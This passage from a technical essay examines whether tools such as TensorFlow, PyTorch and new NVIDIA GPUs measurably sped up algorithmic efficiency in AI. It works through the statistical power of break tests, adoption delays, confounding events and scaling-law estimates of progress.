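SE = 0.5 × 1.732 / (7 × 3.464 × 0.125) = 0.29 doublings per year

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold in 80% of cases, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable change is therefore 2.80 × 0.286 = 0.80 doublings per year. The pace would have to rise from 0.75 to 1.55 doublings per year, cutting the doubling time from 16 months to less than eight.

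Even this is a little optimistic, because 1.96 applies only when the noise level is known. An analyst who has to estimate the noise level from the same 12 points needs a change of about 0.90.

Over a fixed period, the smallest detectable acceleration shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. To detect a 50% acceleration, from 0.75 to 1.125 doublings per year, the series would need 55 points in the same seven years. Extending the series would help more: at the same number of points per year, 20 points over about 12 years would be enough if the break were still in the middle.

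### How large an acceleration would have to be

Each row below varies the base case as stated. Changes and rates are in doublings per year, and all rows use the normal approximation.

| Design | Standard error | Smallest detectable change | Rate needed, from 0.75 | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case: 12 points, known date in the middle | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 2.1 |
| Frontier points only (n = 6) | 0.40 | 1.13 | 1.88 | 2.5 |
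| All 16 models, with s = 1.1 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 2.28 | 3.0 |
| Unknown date | 0.29 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 2.4 |
| Serial correlation of 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 2.9 |
| Event one year before the end | 0.83 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 4.1 |
| Six points, unknown date, correlation of 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.65 | 3.40 | 4.5 |

Keeping only the frontier points halves the sample and makes the noise much harder to estimate, because fitting three parameters to six points leaves three degrees of freedom. Allowing for this raises the smallest detectable change from 1.13 to about 1.7. However, the noise in the frontier points seems to be below 0.5, and with s = 0.31 the same calculation gives about 1.1. Including the other ten models does not solve the problem, because they add more noise than information.

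The row for an unknown date uses 2.95 instead of 1.96. This is the square root of 8.68, the asymptotic critical value Andrews gives for one parameter and 15% trimming, so 1.08 is only a rough figure for a short series.

Serial correlation between neighbouring errors, r, multiplies the variance of a slope by roughly (1 + r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the variance triples and the standard error grows 1.73-fold. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives the same 1.73 figure for environmental measurements. In one of its examples, a trend of 5% per decade takes 16 years of monthly data to detect if the errors are independent, and 23 years if r is 0.5. The tripling of the variance holds for long series. With 12 points the variance grows only 1.7-fold, as in the earlier invented example, and using that factor lowers the smallest detectable change in this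 row from 1.39 to 1.03. But that calculation treats r as known, and Weatherhead and colleagues found that estimating r well takes considerably longer than estimating the size of the noise.

Among the cases with only one problem, an event near the end of the series is the worst. The final year of a 12-point series contains about two points, so their exact dates matter a great deal. The smallest detectable change is 1.8 if the last point falls on the last day and 2.5 if it falls three and a half months earlier. A long adoption lag has the same effect.

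Simulations from health research show the same pattern. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, generated 10,000 artificial series for each combination of length, correlation and break position. Changes in trend were easiest to detect when they came halfway through, and series of ten points consistently gave unreliable estimates. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, concludes that the method can work well with few time points. These results are compatible because a short series is enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. In the AlexNet series, a doubling of the pace would not be large enough.

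If we fit the six records with a line that can bend at the midpoint, the start of December 2015 and within a month of TensorFlow's release, the best fit slows slightly, from 0.82 to 0.70 doublings per year. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.07 to +0.81, or from a drop from 1.29 to 0.22 doublings per year to a rise from 0.36 to 1.17. The break is therefore not statistically significant, but a reader can learn almost nothing from that result about whether progress sped up.

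### Why records are not independent draws

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the points are separate draws around a trend. Records violate this assumption because each new record has to beat the old one, so its value depends on the old one. *An introduction to a general records theory both for dependent data* (2019) describes successive record values as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next value depend on the current one.

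A lucky record keeps ordinary progress out of the series for a while, because later models have to beat it to be included. GoogLeNet, for example, was 0.23 doublings above the trend line through the records, and none of the next seven models in the table beat it. Then MobileNet and ShuffleNet both set records within 11 weeks, the first 0.38 doublings below the line and the second 0.39 above it. An analyst who looked only at the records would see a long pause and then a burst, although researchers published new designs throughout.

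The timing of records can also be correlated. In *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) studied a series that rises by a fixed amount at each step, with independent noise added. They compared the probability of two consecutive records with its value under independence. With bell-shaped noise, a record makes another at the next step less likely. If extreme values are common enough, records cluster instead. The correlation disappears for one noise distribution, and also when there is no trend. So even if the errors of all published models were independent, the records would generally not be, and nobody knows the noise distribution of efficiency data well enough to say whether the correlation is positive or negative.

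Software libraries could also raise the frontier through selection, by letting researchers publish more designs. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. If a library let researchers publish twice as many designs a year, of the same average quality and with the scatter of 1.1 doublings seen in all 16 models, the frontier would rise by about a third of a doubling. This would be a level shift, but if the number of designs kept growing faster than before, it could look like a slope break. Whether to count it as faster algorithmic progress is debatable, because the best available design would be better but the typical one would not.

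The records also share inventions, which are another source of serial correlation. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the 44-fold gain to a few ideas, including sparser connections, batch normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale) and residual connections (shortcuts between layers). When they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, they could not get it to learn.

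### Published tests

Three searches of preprints and one of the wider web found no published Chow test or Bai-Perron analysis of an algorithmic efficiency series around the release of a research tool, though an obscure one may exist. This may be because, given the accelerations required for detection, a test on data like these would most likely have found no break, and that result would have been inconclusive.

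The closest published analysis is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments on eight machine learning research tasks. Its compute multiplier is the computing power the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by what the model needed. This series measures how efficiently models use computing power in experiments, whereas the AlexNet series measures how efficiently a network is trained. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a sup-F test over the model releases, with at least three models on each side of a candidate break, and took the p-value from a bootstrap with 3,000 artificial series.

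The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, with a p-value below 0.001. The multiplier had doubled every 14 months before that date and every three months afterwards, a rise from 0.86 to 4 doublings per year. That increase of more than 3 doublings per year exceeds every threshold in the table above, although the two series differ in noise and spacing. The date was less certain than the existence of a break. When the researchers resampled their tasks and runs, the estimated date fell on the same release only 48% of the time, and most of the other estimates fell on nearby releases.

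The candidate dates were those of the models under test, so the scan did not test the effect of any outside tool. The result also depended on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing power and compared only the same models' final scores, the largest F fell on the same date but was only 7.2 (p = 0.12). They therefore kept a single trend for the scores, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

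## TensorFlow, PyTorch and new GPUs as event dates

To test whether a particular tool sped up progress, an analyst needs a break date that reflects when the tool could first have changed published results. That date is much harder to determine than the tool's release date, which is the obvious choice, and a two-year error can make the test miss most of a real acceleration.

### Release dates and early access

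| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2015 | Google releases TensorFlow as open source |
| January 2017 | PyTorch's public release |
| May 2017 | NVIDIA announces the V100 |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer |
| July 2017 | Fifteen research institutions receive the first V100s |
| November 2017 | Every major computer maker offers the V100 |
| January 2018 | First notable model trained on V100s |
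| December 2018 | PyTorch 1.0 |
| May 2020 | NVIDIA announces the A100 |
| April 2021 | First notable model trained on A100s |
| March 2022 | NVIDIA announces the H100 |
| November 2023 | First notable model trained on H100s |

The V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs, and the Transformer is the network design used in today's language models. The dates of the first notable models come from Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable if it is highly cited or set a record. These are publication dates, so the models were trained somewhat earlier.

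Some researchers had each tool before the public did. *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2015) announced the library's open release on 9 November 2015, when all of Google's deep learning researchers were already using it. They had earlier used DistBelief, an internal system from 2011, to train GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition and is the second record in OpenAI's AlexNet-level series. Two of the four later records, MobileNet and EfficientNet-b0, also came from Google, so the public release date is of little use as an event date for half of the series' six records.

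PyTorch had around 100 alpha testers at companies and universities before its release, according to Packt. Chintala (2022), who co-led the team, recalls in *Decisions and Pivots* that it concentrated on researchers in the first year. *Inside Volta* (Durant, 2017) gives 10 May 2017 as the V100's announcement date. NVIDIA gave the first 15 V100s to academic labs at a computer vision conference in Honolulu that July, and Feldman (2017), in *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild*, expected wider availability within the quarter. The V100 became generally available through computer makers on 13 November, when NVIDIA (2017) also listed the major cloud providers as customers. An analyst could defend any of these three dates, which span six months, as the release date. Early access is a bigger problem for AI systems that companies use internally long before they sell them.

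The release of PyTorch 1.0 is a poor event date for research. Researchers had been using PyTorch for experiments since early 2017, and the new version mostly helped users move finished models into products. Facebook, which developed the library, had also already shown a preview of version 1.0 in October 2018.

### From release to published results

A new tool can change the trend in an efficiency series only after researchers adopt it, they run experiments faster, some of those experiments lead to a more efficient design, and somebody publishes the design. Good data are available only for the adoption step.

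PyTorch spread quickly for research software, but took about two years to overtake TensorFlow. Users began posting PyTorch versions of papers within days of its release. By PyTorch's first anniversary, its team had counted 87 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that mentioned PyTorch, against 228 that mentioned TensorFlow. Monthly mentions in preprints were 72 for PyTorch and 273 for TensorFlow. The older libraries Caffe and Theano still had 94 and 53, more than two years after TensorFlow's release.

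For *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (The Gradient, 2019), Horace He searched papers from the main conferences for the names "TensorFlow" and "PyTorch". He excluded papers that mentioned both and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, who might favour their employer's library. The shares below are based on his counts.

| Conference | Field | PyTorch papers, 2018 | PyTorch papers, 2019 | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 |
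| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR | Vision | 82 | 280 | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL | Language | 12 | 66 | 26% | 76% |
| ACL | Language | 26 | 103 | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR | General | 24 | 70 | 31% | 57% |
| ICML | General | 23 | 69 | 37% | 57% |

These shares cover only papers that named exactly one of the two libraries. Across the five conferences, PyTorch papers rose from 167 to 588, while TensorFlow papers rose only from 278 to 285. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* counted all preprints that mention each library and found roughly 1,800 for each in the first half of 2019. PyTorch's figure had almost tripled in a year. The two counts differ on which library was ahead, probably because papers can mention a library without using it and because Horace He excluded Google's researchers. Both show PyTorch's use still rising steeply more than two years after its release.

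The AlexNet-level series ends in May 2019, so it has almost no data from the period when most researchers used PyTorch. A test for a break in January 2017 would therefore compare the years before PyTorch with the years when people were learning it. Many of these people had already used TensorFlow or another working library, so they gained less from switching than from having a library at all.

GPUs spread more slowly. The following counts use Epoch AI's data on notable models up to August 2025.

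| Chip | From announcement to first notable model | Notable models one year after the first | Notable models in total | Half of the total reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 9 months | 7 | 68 | January 2021 |
| A100 | 11 months | 16 | 85 | March 2023 |
| H100 | 20 months | 16 | 24, still rising | |

Half of the notable V100 models came out more than three and a half years after the chip's announcement, by which time NVIDIA had been promoting its successor for eight months. Only nine of the models had appeared when the AlexNet-level series ended. The counts include only models whose hardware the developers disclosed or Epoch could work out, so the true first uses may be earlier.

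Old chips also remain in use. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, defining frontier models as the ten largest by training compute when published. The median was 3.9 years for the V100 and its successors. Researchers therefore use several generations of chips at once, and the average speed of their hardware rises gradually even though each new chip is released on a particular day.

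According to the same analysis, publication often comes weeks or months after training finishes. Conferences add further delay. Researchers submitted ICLR 2019 papers in September 2018, so the 2019 figures in the table partly reflect choices made in mid-2018. There seems to be no estimate for the step in between, from faster experiments to a better design. It probably takes anywhere from weeks, for a better learning rate schedule, to years, for a new kind of network.

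### Why a faster GPU has only an indirect effect

*NVIDIA Launches Volta GPU and GPU Cloud Platform* (Digital Engineering 24/7, 2017) reports NVIDIA's claim that the V100's peak speed was five times that of the previous generation. This speedup does not change any point in an efficiency series, because a design needs the same number of operations on any chip. A faster chip improves efficiency only if researchers use the time saved to run more experiments and one of them yields a design that needs fewer operations.

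The strength of this effect is hard to guess. Five times as many experiments will not produce five times as many discoveries if researchers try their most promising ideas first, or if they spend most of their time thinking and writing code. Cheap computing power could even slow efficiency gains, because a team with plenty of it has less reason to look for designs that save operations.

Software libraries also act mainly through researchers' time. Google's *TensorFlow*, a post for general readers, said the library could build and train networks up to five times faster than DistBelief, while Dean and Monga wrote that it was twice as fast on some benchmarks. TensorFlow and PyTorch differed little in speed because both pass most of the work to the same low-level routines from the chip makers. The Gradient attributes PyTorch's success to its simplicity, because researchers work with small datasets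 and few GPUs and care most about how quickly they can try an idea. Libraries also restrict which ideas are easy to try, according to the article. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran about 100 times slower on existing GPU software than they could have. A popular library may therefore speed up work on the designs it supports and slow down work on others, and the efficiency series would show only the net result.

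### How a delay shrinks the estimate

If an analyst puts the break at a tool's release, in the middle of the series, but the slope changes only later, the analyst will underestimate the change in slope. The size of the underestimate can be calculated from the same trend model that gave the smallest detectable change of 0.80 doublings per year for 12 points over seven years.

Measure time in fractions of the series, so that it runs from 0 to 1 with the assumed break at ½. The regressor for the slope change is zero before the break and rises in a straight line afterwards. After removing everything a single straight line could imitate, a shallow V remains:

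r = |t − ½|/2 − 1/8

Its variance is 1/192. If the true change starts later by a fraction d of the series, the covariance of r with the true effect is (1 − 12d² + 16d³)/192. The regression estimates the slope change by dividing this covariance by the variance, so

estimated change = true change × (1 − 12d² + 16d³)

This holds for any delay up to the end of the series (d = ½), whether or not the two lines have to meet at the break. By symmetry, the estimate shrinks just as much if early access makes the change start sooner than the analyst assumed.

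Short delays have little effect on the estimated change in pace, because d enters the formula only as a square and a cube. In a seven-year series, a delay of six months lowers the estimate by 6%, one year by 20%, 1.75 years (a quarter of the series) by 50%, and two and a half years by 80%. With a delay of 1.75 years, a jump from 0.75 to 1.5 doublings per year would on average be estimated as a rise to 1.125.

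Adoption is usually gradual, so a more realistic assumption is that the slope rises evenly from its old to its new value over a fraction w of the series. Some researchers then have no delay, some have the full delay w, and the factor is the average over all delays in between:

estimated change = true change × (1 − 4w² + 4w³)

In a seven-year series, the test recovers 77% of the change on average if adoption takes two years, and half if it takes three and a half years, until the end of the series. Discovery and publication add further delays. If nothing changes for one year and adoption then proceeds evenly over two years, the estimate falls to 41% of the true change. The pace would then have to rise by almost two doublings per year for an 80% chance of detection.

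Both formulas assume that the tool changes only the slope. A one-off jump that phases in gradually has the opposite effect, because the climb to the new level looks like a faster trend. If a tool doubled efficiency once, with the gain spread evenly over the two years after its release, the slope increase estimated by the same regression would average 0.30 doublings per year, even though the long-run pace had not changed.

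Health researchers have faced the same problem with policies that take effect gradually. *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined monthly births at five Ethiopian health centres before and after the government made delivery care free. In a standard model with the break at the start of the policy, the estimated increase in the monthly trend was 1.43 births. Allowing the effect to phase in over several months reduced the estimate to between 0.18 and 0.88, depending on the length and shape of the transition. *Introducing activation functions into segmented regression model to address lag effects* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) simulated series of 60 points with a jump and a slope change that phased in together. The standard model's average error in the slope change was 11% when the transition took two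 time points and 74% when it took ten.

The estimated timing can be just as wrong. In *Estimating effects of health policy interventions using interrupted time-series analyses*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022) simulated 18 years of monthly death rates with a policy that needed two years to take full effect. In one scenario, the policy prevented one death in its first year, but a model that assumed an immediate drop estimated 45.

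### Ways to allow for the delay

Each of the four ways to deal with a delay has a drawback. The table gives the smallest detectable change in slope, in doublings per year, for 12 points over seven years with a release in the middle and noise of 0.5 doublings. The slope is assumed to change all at once at the end of the delay.

| Delay | Break at the release | Break at the end of the delay | Delay period left out | Unknown date |
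| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 1.75 years | 1.60 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| 2 years | 2.03 | 1.45 | 2.09 | 1.96 |

If the analyst knows the delay exactly, moving the break to the right date always works best, although some power is still lost because the later date leaves less data on the new slope. The delay has to come from outside the series, since estimating it from the series would mean searching for a date again. *The impact of policy interventions to promote the uptake of biosimilar medicines*, a Belgian study of cheaper versions of biological drugs, used a nine-month lag for hospital products, the average length of a hospital's tendering procedure. The conference counts could serve the same purpose for PyTorch, but they cover only adoption and not the time until a discovery.

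If the delay is uncertain, the analyst can declare a transition window and either leave out the points inside it or fit a separate line to them. Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues (2014), in *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, took the first approach with a programme to improve ambulance care in England. Leaving out the first 12 weeks lowered the estimated extra improvement in the odds of full treatment for heart attacks from 4% to 2% a month, without widening the confidence interval. Losing those weeks did little harm because the data were weekly and covered 86 weeks after the start. In the efficiency series, a two-year window leaves only two or three points at the end. The estimated size of the change is then correct on average, but the smallest detectable change is 2.09, slightly worse than the 2.03 from ignoring the delay.

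When adoption is gradual, an adoption-weighted regressor keeps all the data points. It rises at a rate proportional to the share of researchers who use the tool, instead of switching from zero to a straight line at the release. For even adoption over two years, this lowers the smallest detectable change from 1.04 doublings per year with a break at the release to 0.98, while a two-year window would raise it to 2.09. The gain is small and depends on using the right adoption curve. If the effect was immediate, the weighted regressor would overstate it by 14%. The data may not show which curve is right. In the Ethiopian study, four transition curves fitted almost equally well, but the slope change from one was five times as large as that from another.

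Searching for the break date does not require knowing the delay, but the break must be about a third larger to be detected than if its date were known. In this example, searching has more power than fixing the break at the release only once the delay reaches about two years. The bigger problem is attributing the break to a cause. In *Nursing workforce trends in Kazakhstan, 2003–2024*, Ospanova, Issayeva and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of a 2014 reform of nurses' training in 22 years of annual data. A test with the break fixed at 2014 found a highly significant change in trend. A search put the break at 2012, two years before the reform, with a 95% interval from 2010 to 2014. Even a break fixed at 2017 was significant. The researchers concluded that the reform was not the cause, partly because its first students did not graduate until 2018. The break dates alone could not have ruled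 out the reform, since the interval just included 2014.

### Several causes within a few months

The same four-year interval, centred on mid-2017, would contain the releases of TensorFlow, PyTorch and PyTorch 1.0, as well as the Transformer and the V100. Four of the events in the timeline, from PyTorch's release to the first V100 deliveries, fell within about six months. An analyst who found a break in 2017 would have no statistical reason to attribute it to any one of these events over the others.

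Fitting a separate slope change for each event does not help separate their effects. PyTorch and the Transformer came out about five months apart. Even if both had fallen in the middle of a seven-year series, their regressors would have a correlation of 0.98 after removing the common trend. The standard error of each slope change would rise from 0.29 to 1.5 doublings per year, and the smallest detectable change would be about 4.2 doublings per year. A series of 12 points might not have any between the two dates. The analyst could still test for a single change in 2017 with the usual precision, but the estimate would combine the effects of everything that happened around then.

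Leaving a rival event out of the model does not solve the problem either. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* added a second jump, half as large as the first, to very short simulated series. Models that omitted the second jump overestimated the first. When a shock is temporary, a study can exclude the affected period. *Drug supply changes associated with a key policy on drug shortages* did this in its analysis of a Chinese reform, excluding the months of the first COVID-19 outbreak. The Transformer permanently changed how researchers build language models, so excluding a few months would not remove its effect.

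The Transformer may not be a rival cause. Google's researchers trained it on eight P100s, the GPU generation before the V100, and released their code in TensorFlow. If the new tools helped them find the design, or find it sooner, then the Transformer is one of the ways those tools sped up progress. Treating it as a separate event would then subtract part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

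Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend comparison series for such cases, either an outcome that the intervention could not have affected or several places that introduced it at different times. Research fields could serve as the places. PyTorch's share rose by 50 percentage points in a year at NAACL, a language conference, but by only 20 at ICML, which covers machine learning in general. If PyTorch sped up progress, efficiency should have accelerated sooner or more strongly in language tasks than elsewhere. But language researchers were also the first to take up the Transformer, so PyTorch would appear to have sped up progress in this comparison even if it had no effect.

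## Efficiency rates estimated from image and language models

Retraining every design to the same target, as Hernandez and Brown did at AlexNet's level, is too expensive for large language models, so researchers mostly infer efficiency from results that developers have published. The published models differ in size, training data and score, so researchers fit an equation to separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of a later date. This method uses hundreds of models instead of 16, which should help a break test. But the efficiency trend is then an estimate, and its errors are larger and harder to untangle than the noise in a set of retrained networks.

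### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the "Chinchilla" law of 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. To bring in algorithmic progress, they multiplied the other two terms by factors that shrink steadily with time t, in years:

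L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) · e^(−ht)

A later model then reaches a lower loss with the same N and D, as if it had more of both. The exponent β measures how much extra data lowers the loss, and h measures how much a later release date lowers it. The value of a given amount of data therefore grows at a continuous rate of h/β per year, doubling every (β/h) · ln 2 years. The value of a given number of parameters doubles every (α/g) · ln 2 years. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the number of efficiency doublings per year is the sum of the doublings per year for data and for parameters.

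The published estimates are α = 0.068, g = 0.004, β = 0.040 and h = 0.036. They imply 0.08 doublings per year from better use of parameters and 1.30 from better use of data, which together double efficiency every 8.7 months. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues resampled the data and refitted the equation 100 times, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Neither g nor h differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resampled data, one tends to be high when the other is low, so only their combined effect is measurable.

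The sample had about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on one of three standard text collections. The researchers chose their preferred equation from around 90 variants after checking how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. The equation omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data.

The method comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, an earlier study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022). They modelled the accuracy of 124 ImageNet classifiers as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for computing power and one for data, each with its own time term. They estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with an interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

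| Estimate | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Doublings per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image models | 8.95 (3.55–25.4) | 1.3 (0.5–3.4) |
| Language models, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 1.4 (0.8–2.7) |
| Language models, ten best equations pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 1.5 (0.7–8.0) |
| Language models, counting repeated text | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 3.4 (0.6–8.6) |

The last row counts text again each time a model trains on it, and excludes about 90 models whose number of repetitions is unknown. Assuming a single pass for those models instead brings the median back to 9.1 months.

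The two studies describe progress only up to 2022 and 2023. The language study covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, so it leaves out the later methods that produced reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues list newer estimates for the whole training process of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, or 1.8 and 3.3 doublings per year. Comparing these figures with the older ones would not reveal an acceleration, because they measure different things.

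### How a doubling of the pace fits inside the interval

The interval for language models runs from 0.84 to 2.67 doublings per year, so its upper end is more than three times its lower end. If the true rate had doubled from 0.95 in the first half of the period to 1.9 in the second, the average would be 1.43, which matches the published estimate, and both rates would lie inside the interval.

The interval also allows a rough estimate of the smallest detectable change in pace. It corresponds to a standard error of about 0.47 doublings per year for the average pace. With evenly spaced points, the standard error of a slope change at the midpoint is four times that of the overall slope, because each half has half the points and half the time span. The standard error of the change is therefore about 1.9 doublings per year, and the smallest detectable change is about 5.2 doublings per year.

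This is probably too pessimistic, because part of the uncertainty comes from the exponents α and β, which affect both halves alike and so matter less when comparing them. But even if three quarters of the variance came from the exponents and cancelled, the smallest detectable change would still be 2.6 doublings per year, nearly three times the change in the example. The real sample is also sparse before 2017, which makes the early pace especially hard to measure.

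### What the studies found about changes in the rate

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because a separate estimate for each year would have been too noisy, so they did not test for a change. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant, because their data are "simply not sufficiently high quality" to determine whether it was.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change in the rate of progress by letting it differ before and after the start of a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. The median doubling time was shorter after every cutoff. The difference was pronounced for 2017 and slight for the other years. They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that the test had too little power to rule out smaller changes.

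Picking out 2017 after testing five dates makes a false alarm more likely, so the result is only limited evidence that PyTorch, which came out at the start of that year, mattered. The five comparisons also share most of their models, so their agreement on the direction of the change is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The Transformer was introduced five months after PyTorch. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in computing power, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is nearly three doublings of efficiency, or two years of progress at the average pace. A one-off gain of this size just after the cutoff could easily be mistaken for a faster trend. When they tried to remove this effect by keeping only the 127 models that were not Transformers, the central estimate of the doubling time was similar, at 8.8 months, but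 the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative doubling time would mean that efficiency was getting worse, so the data from these models, about half of the sample, do not establish that there was any progress.

A change in measurement can also look like a break. The language benchmarks report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by around 10%. In one otherwise unchanged network, splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered perplexity by about 30%, as much as three years of progress would. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues expect this switch to appear in their data as a one-time gain from around the first GPT model onwards. Allowing for vocabulary size hardly changed the average doubling time, but the apparent timing of progress within the period could still have changed.

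With more data, researchers don't have to assume a constant rate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated a separate level of efficiency for each of three periods. The computing power needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, which is about 1.8 doublings of efficiency per year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. Three levels give only two rates to compare, but the method could use more periods if the data were good enough.

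The models vary far more in efficiency than the retrained image networks did. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing power 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. For a bell-shaped distribution, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings, four times the figure assumed for the AlexNet series. If all 809 models were independent and equally noisy, the same formula as before would give a smallest detectable change of 1.1 doublings per year for a break midway through the two and a half years. This is worse than the 0.80 for the 12-point AlexNet-type series because the extra noise and shorter period outweigh having 67 times as many models.

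### Gains that grow with computing power

The equations above treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tests this assumption by training small Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more computing power with either design.

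Most of the other inventions they tried, such as better ways of encoding word positions, each saved less than a factor of two, and the saving did not seem to depend on scale. The improvements also overlapped, since multiplying the individual gains gave a combined factor of 21.7, but using them all together gave a measured factor of only 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023:

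| Source of gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with computing power and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The original version of the study extrapolated to larger runs, and the summary of that version by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, gave 91%. Extrapolating the 8-month doubling time gives a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or inventions they did not test could explain the difference.

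The evidence for scale dependence is good at small sizes but much weaker at large ones. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used about a million times the computing power at which the fitted range begins. Small errors in the slopes grow over an increase that large, although the two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total when the researchers raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found some evidence against scale dependence, because equations in which the exponents change over time explained little of the progress in their sample. However, their data are noisy enough that they could have missed the effect.

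If the gains depend on scale, faster growth in computing power can create a break in measured efficiency without any new invention. Suppose a new design needs a tenth as much computing power as the old one in a run of one unit, and its advantage doubles each time the run grows eightfold. Developers enlarge their runs eightfold every two years until year 4, then eightfold every year.

| Year | Size of the largest run | Advantage over the old design |
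| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 |
| 5 | 512 | 80 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 160 |

Measured against the old design, efficiency improves by half a doubling per year up to year 4 and by a full doubling per year afterwards. A break test would correctly detect that the slope had doubled. But researchers invented nothing after year 0, and the developers' spending caused the break.

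The effect could be large. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of recent Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, or 0.70 doublings, when training runs grow at their historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. If training runs instead grew tenfold a year and the same relation held, the advantage would grow by 1.15 doublings a year. That increase of 0.44 doublings per year is larger than the 50% acceleration that would have taken 55 points to detect in the AlexNet-type series.

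Measured progress depends just as much on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the same recent models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, with ordinary Transformers. The advantage is then a constant factor of two, so measured progress is zero. Retraining to a fixed target avoids most of this problem because the performance level stays the same and each design contributes one number to the series.

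### Estimates from combined benchmarks

The language study needed benchmarks that researchers had used for a decade, but few recent models have published results on them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues instead started from their combined capability scores, C. In their equation, C = k log F + b, training compute F and algorithm quality b both rise over time, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression on all models. They therefore estimated k within families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in size. They then subtracted k log F from each model's score and measured how fast the remaining b rose among the leading models.

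The three usable families, all from Meta, had only four models each. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The result depends heavily on the choice of family and method:

| Method | Gain per year (95% interval) | Doublings per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three families | 6 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA family | 5 (2–10) | 2.3 |
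| LLaMA 2 family | 4 (1–10) | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 20 (7–50) | 4.3 |
| One regression on date and computing power | 20 (7–40) | 4.3 |
| Direct comparisons | 2–400 | 1–8.6 |

LLaMA 3.1 gives the highest family estimate because it has the lowest k, 0.12. A lower k means that more computing power adds less to the score, so better algorithms have to account for more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust this estimate less than the other two but find no good reason to exclude it.

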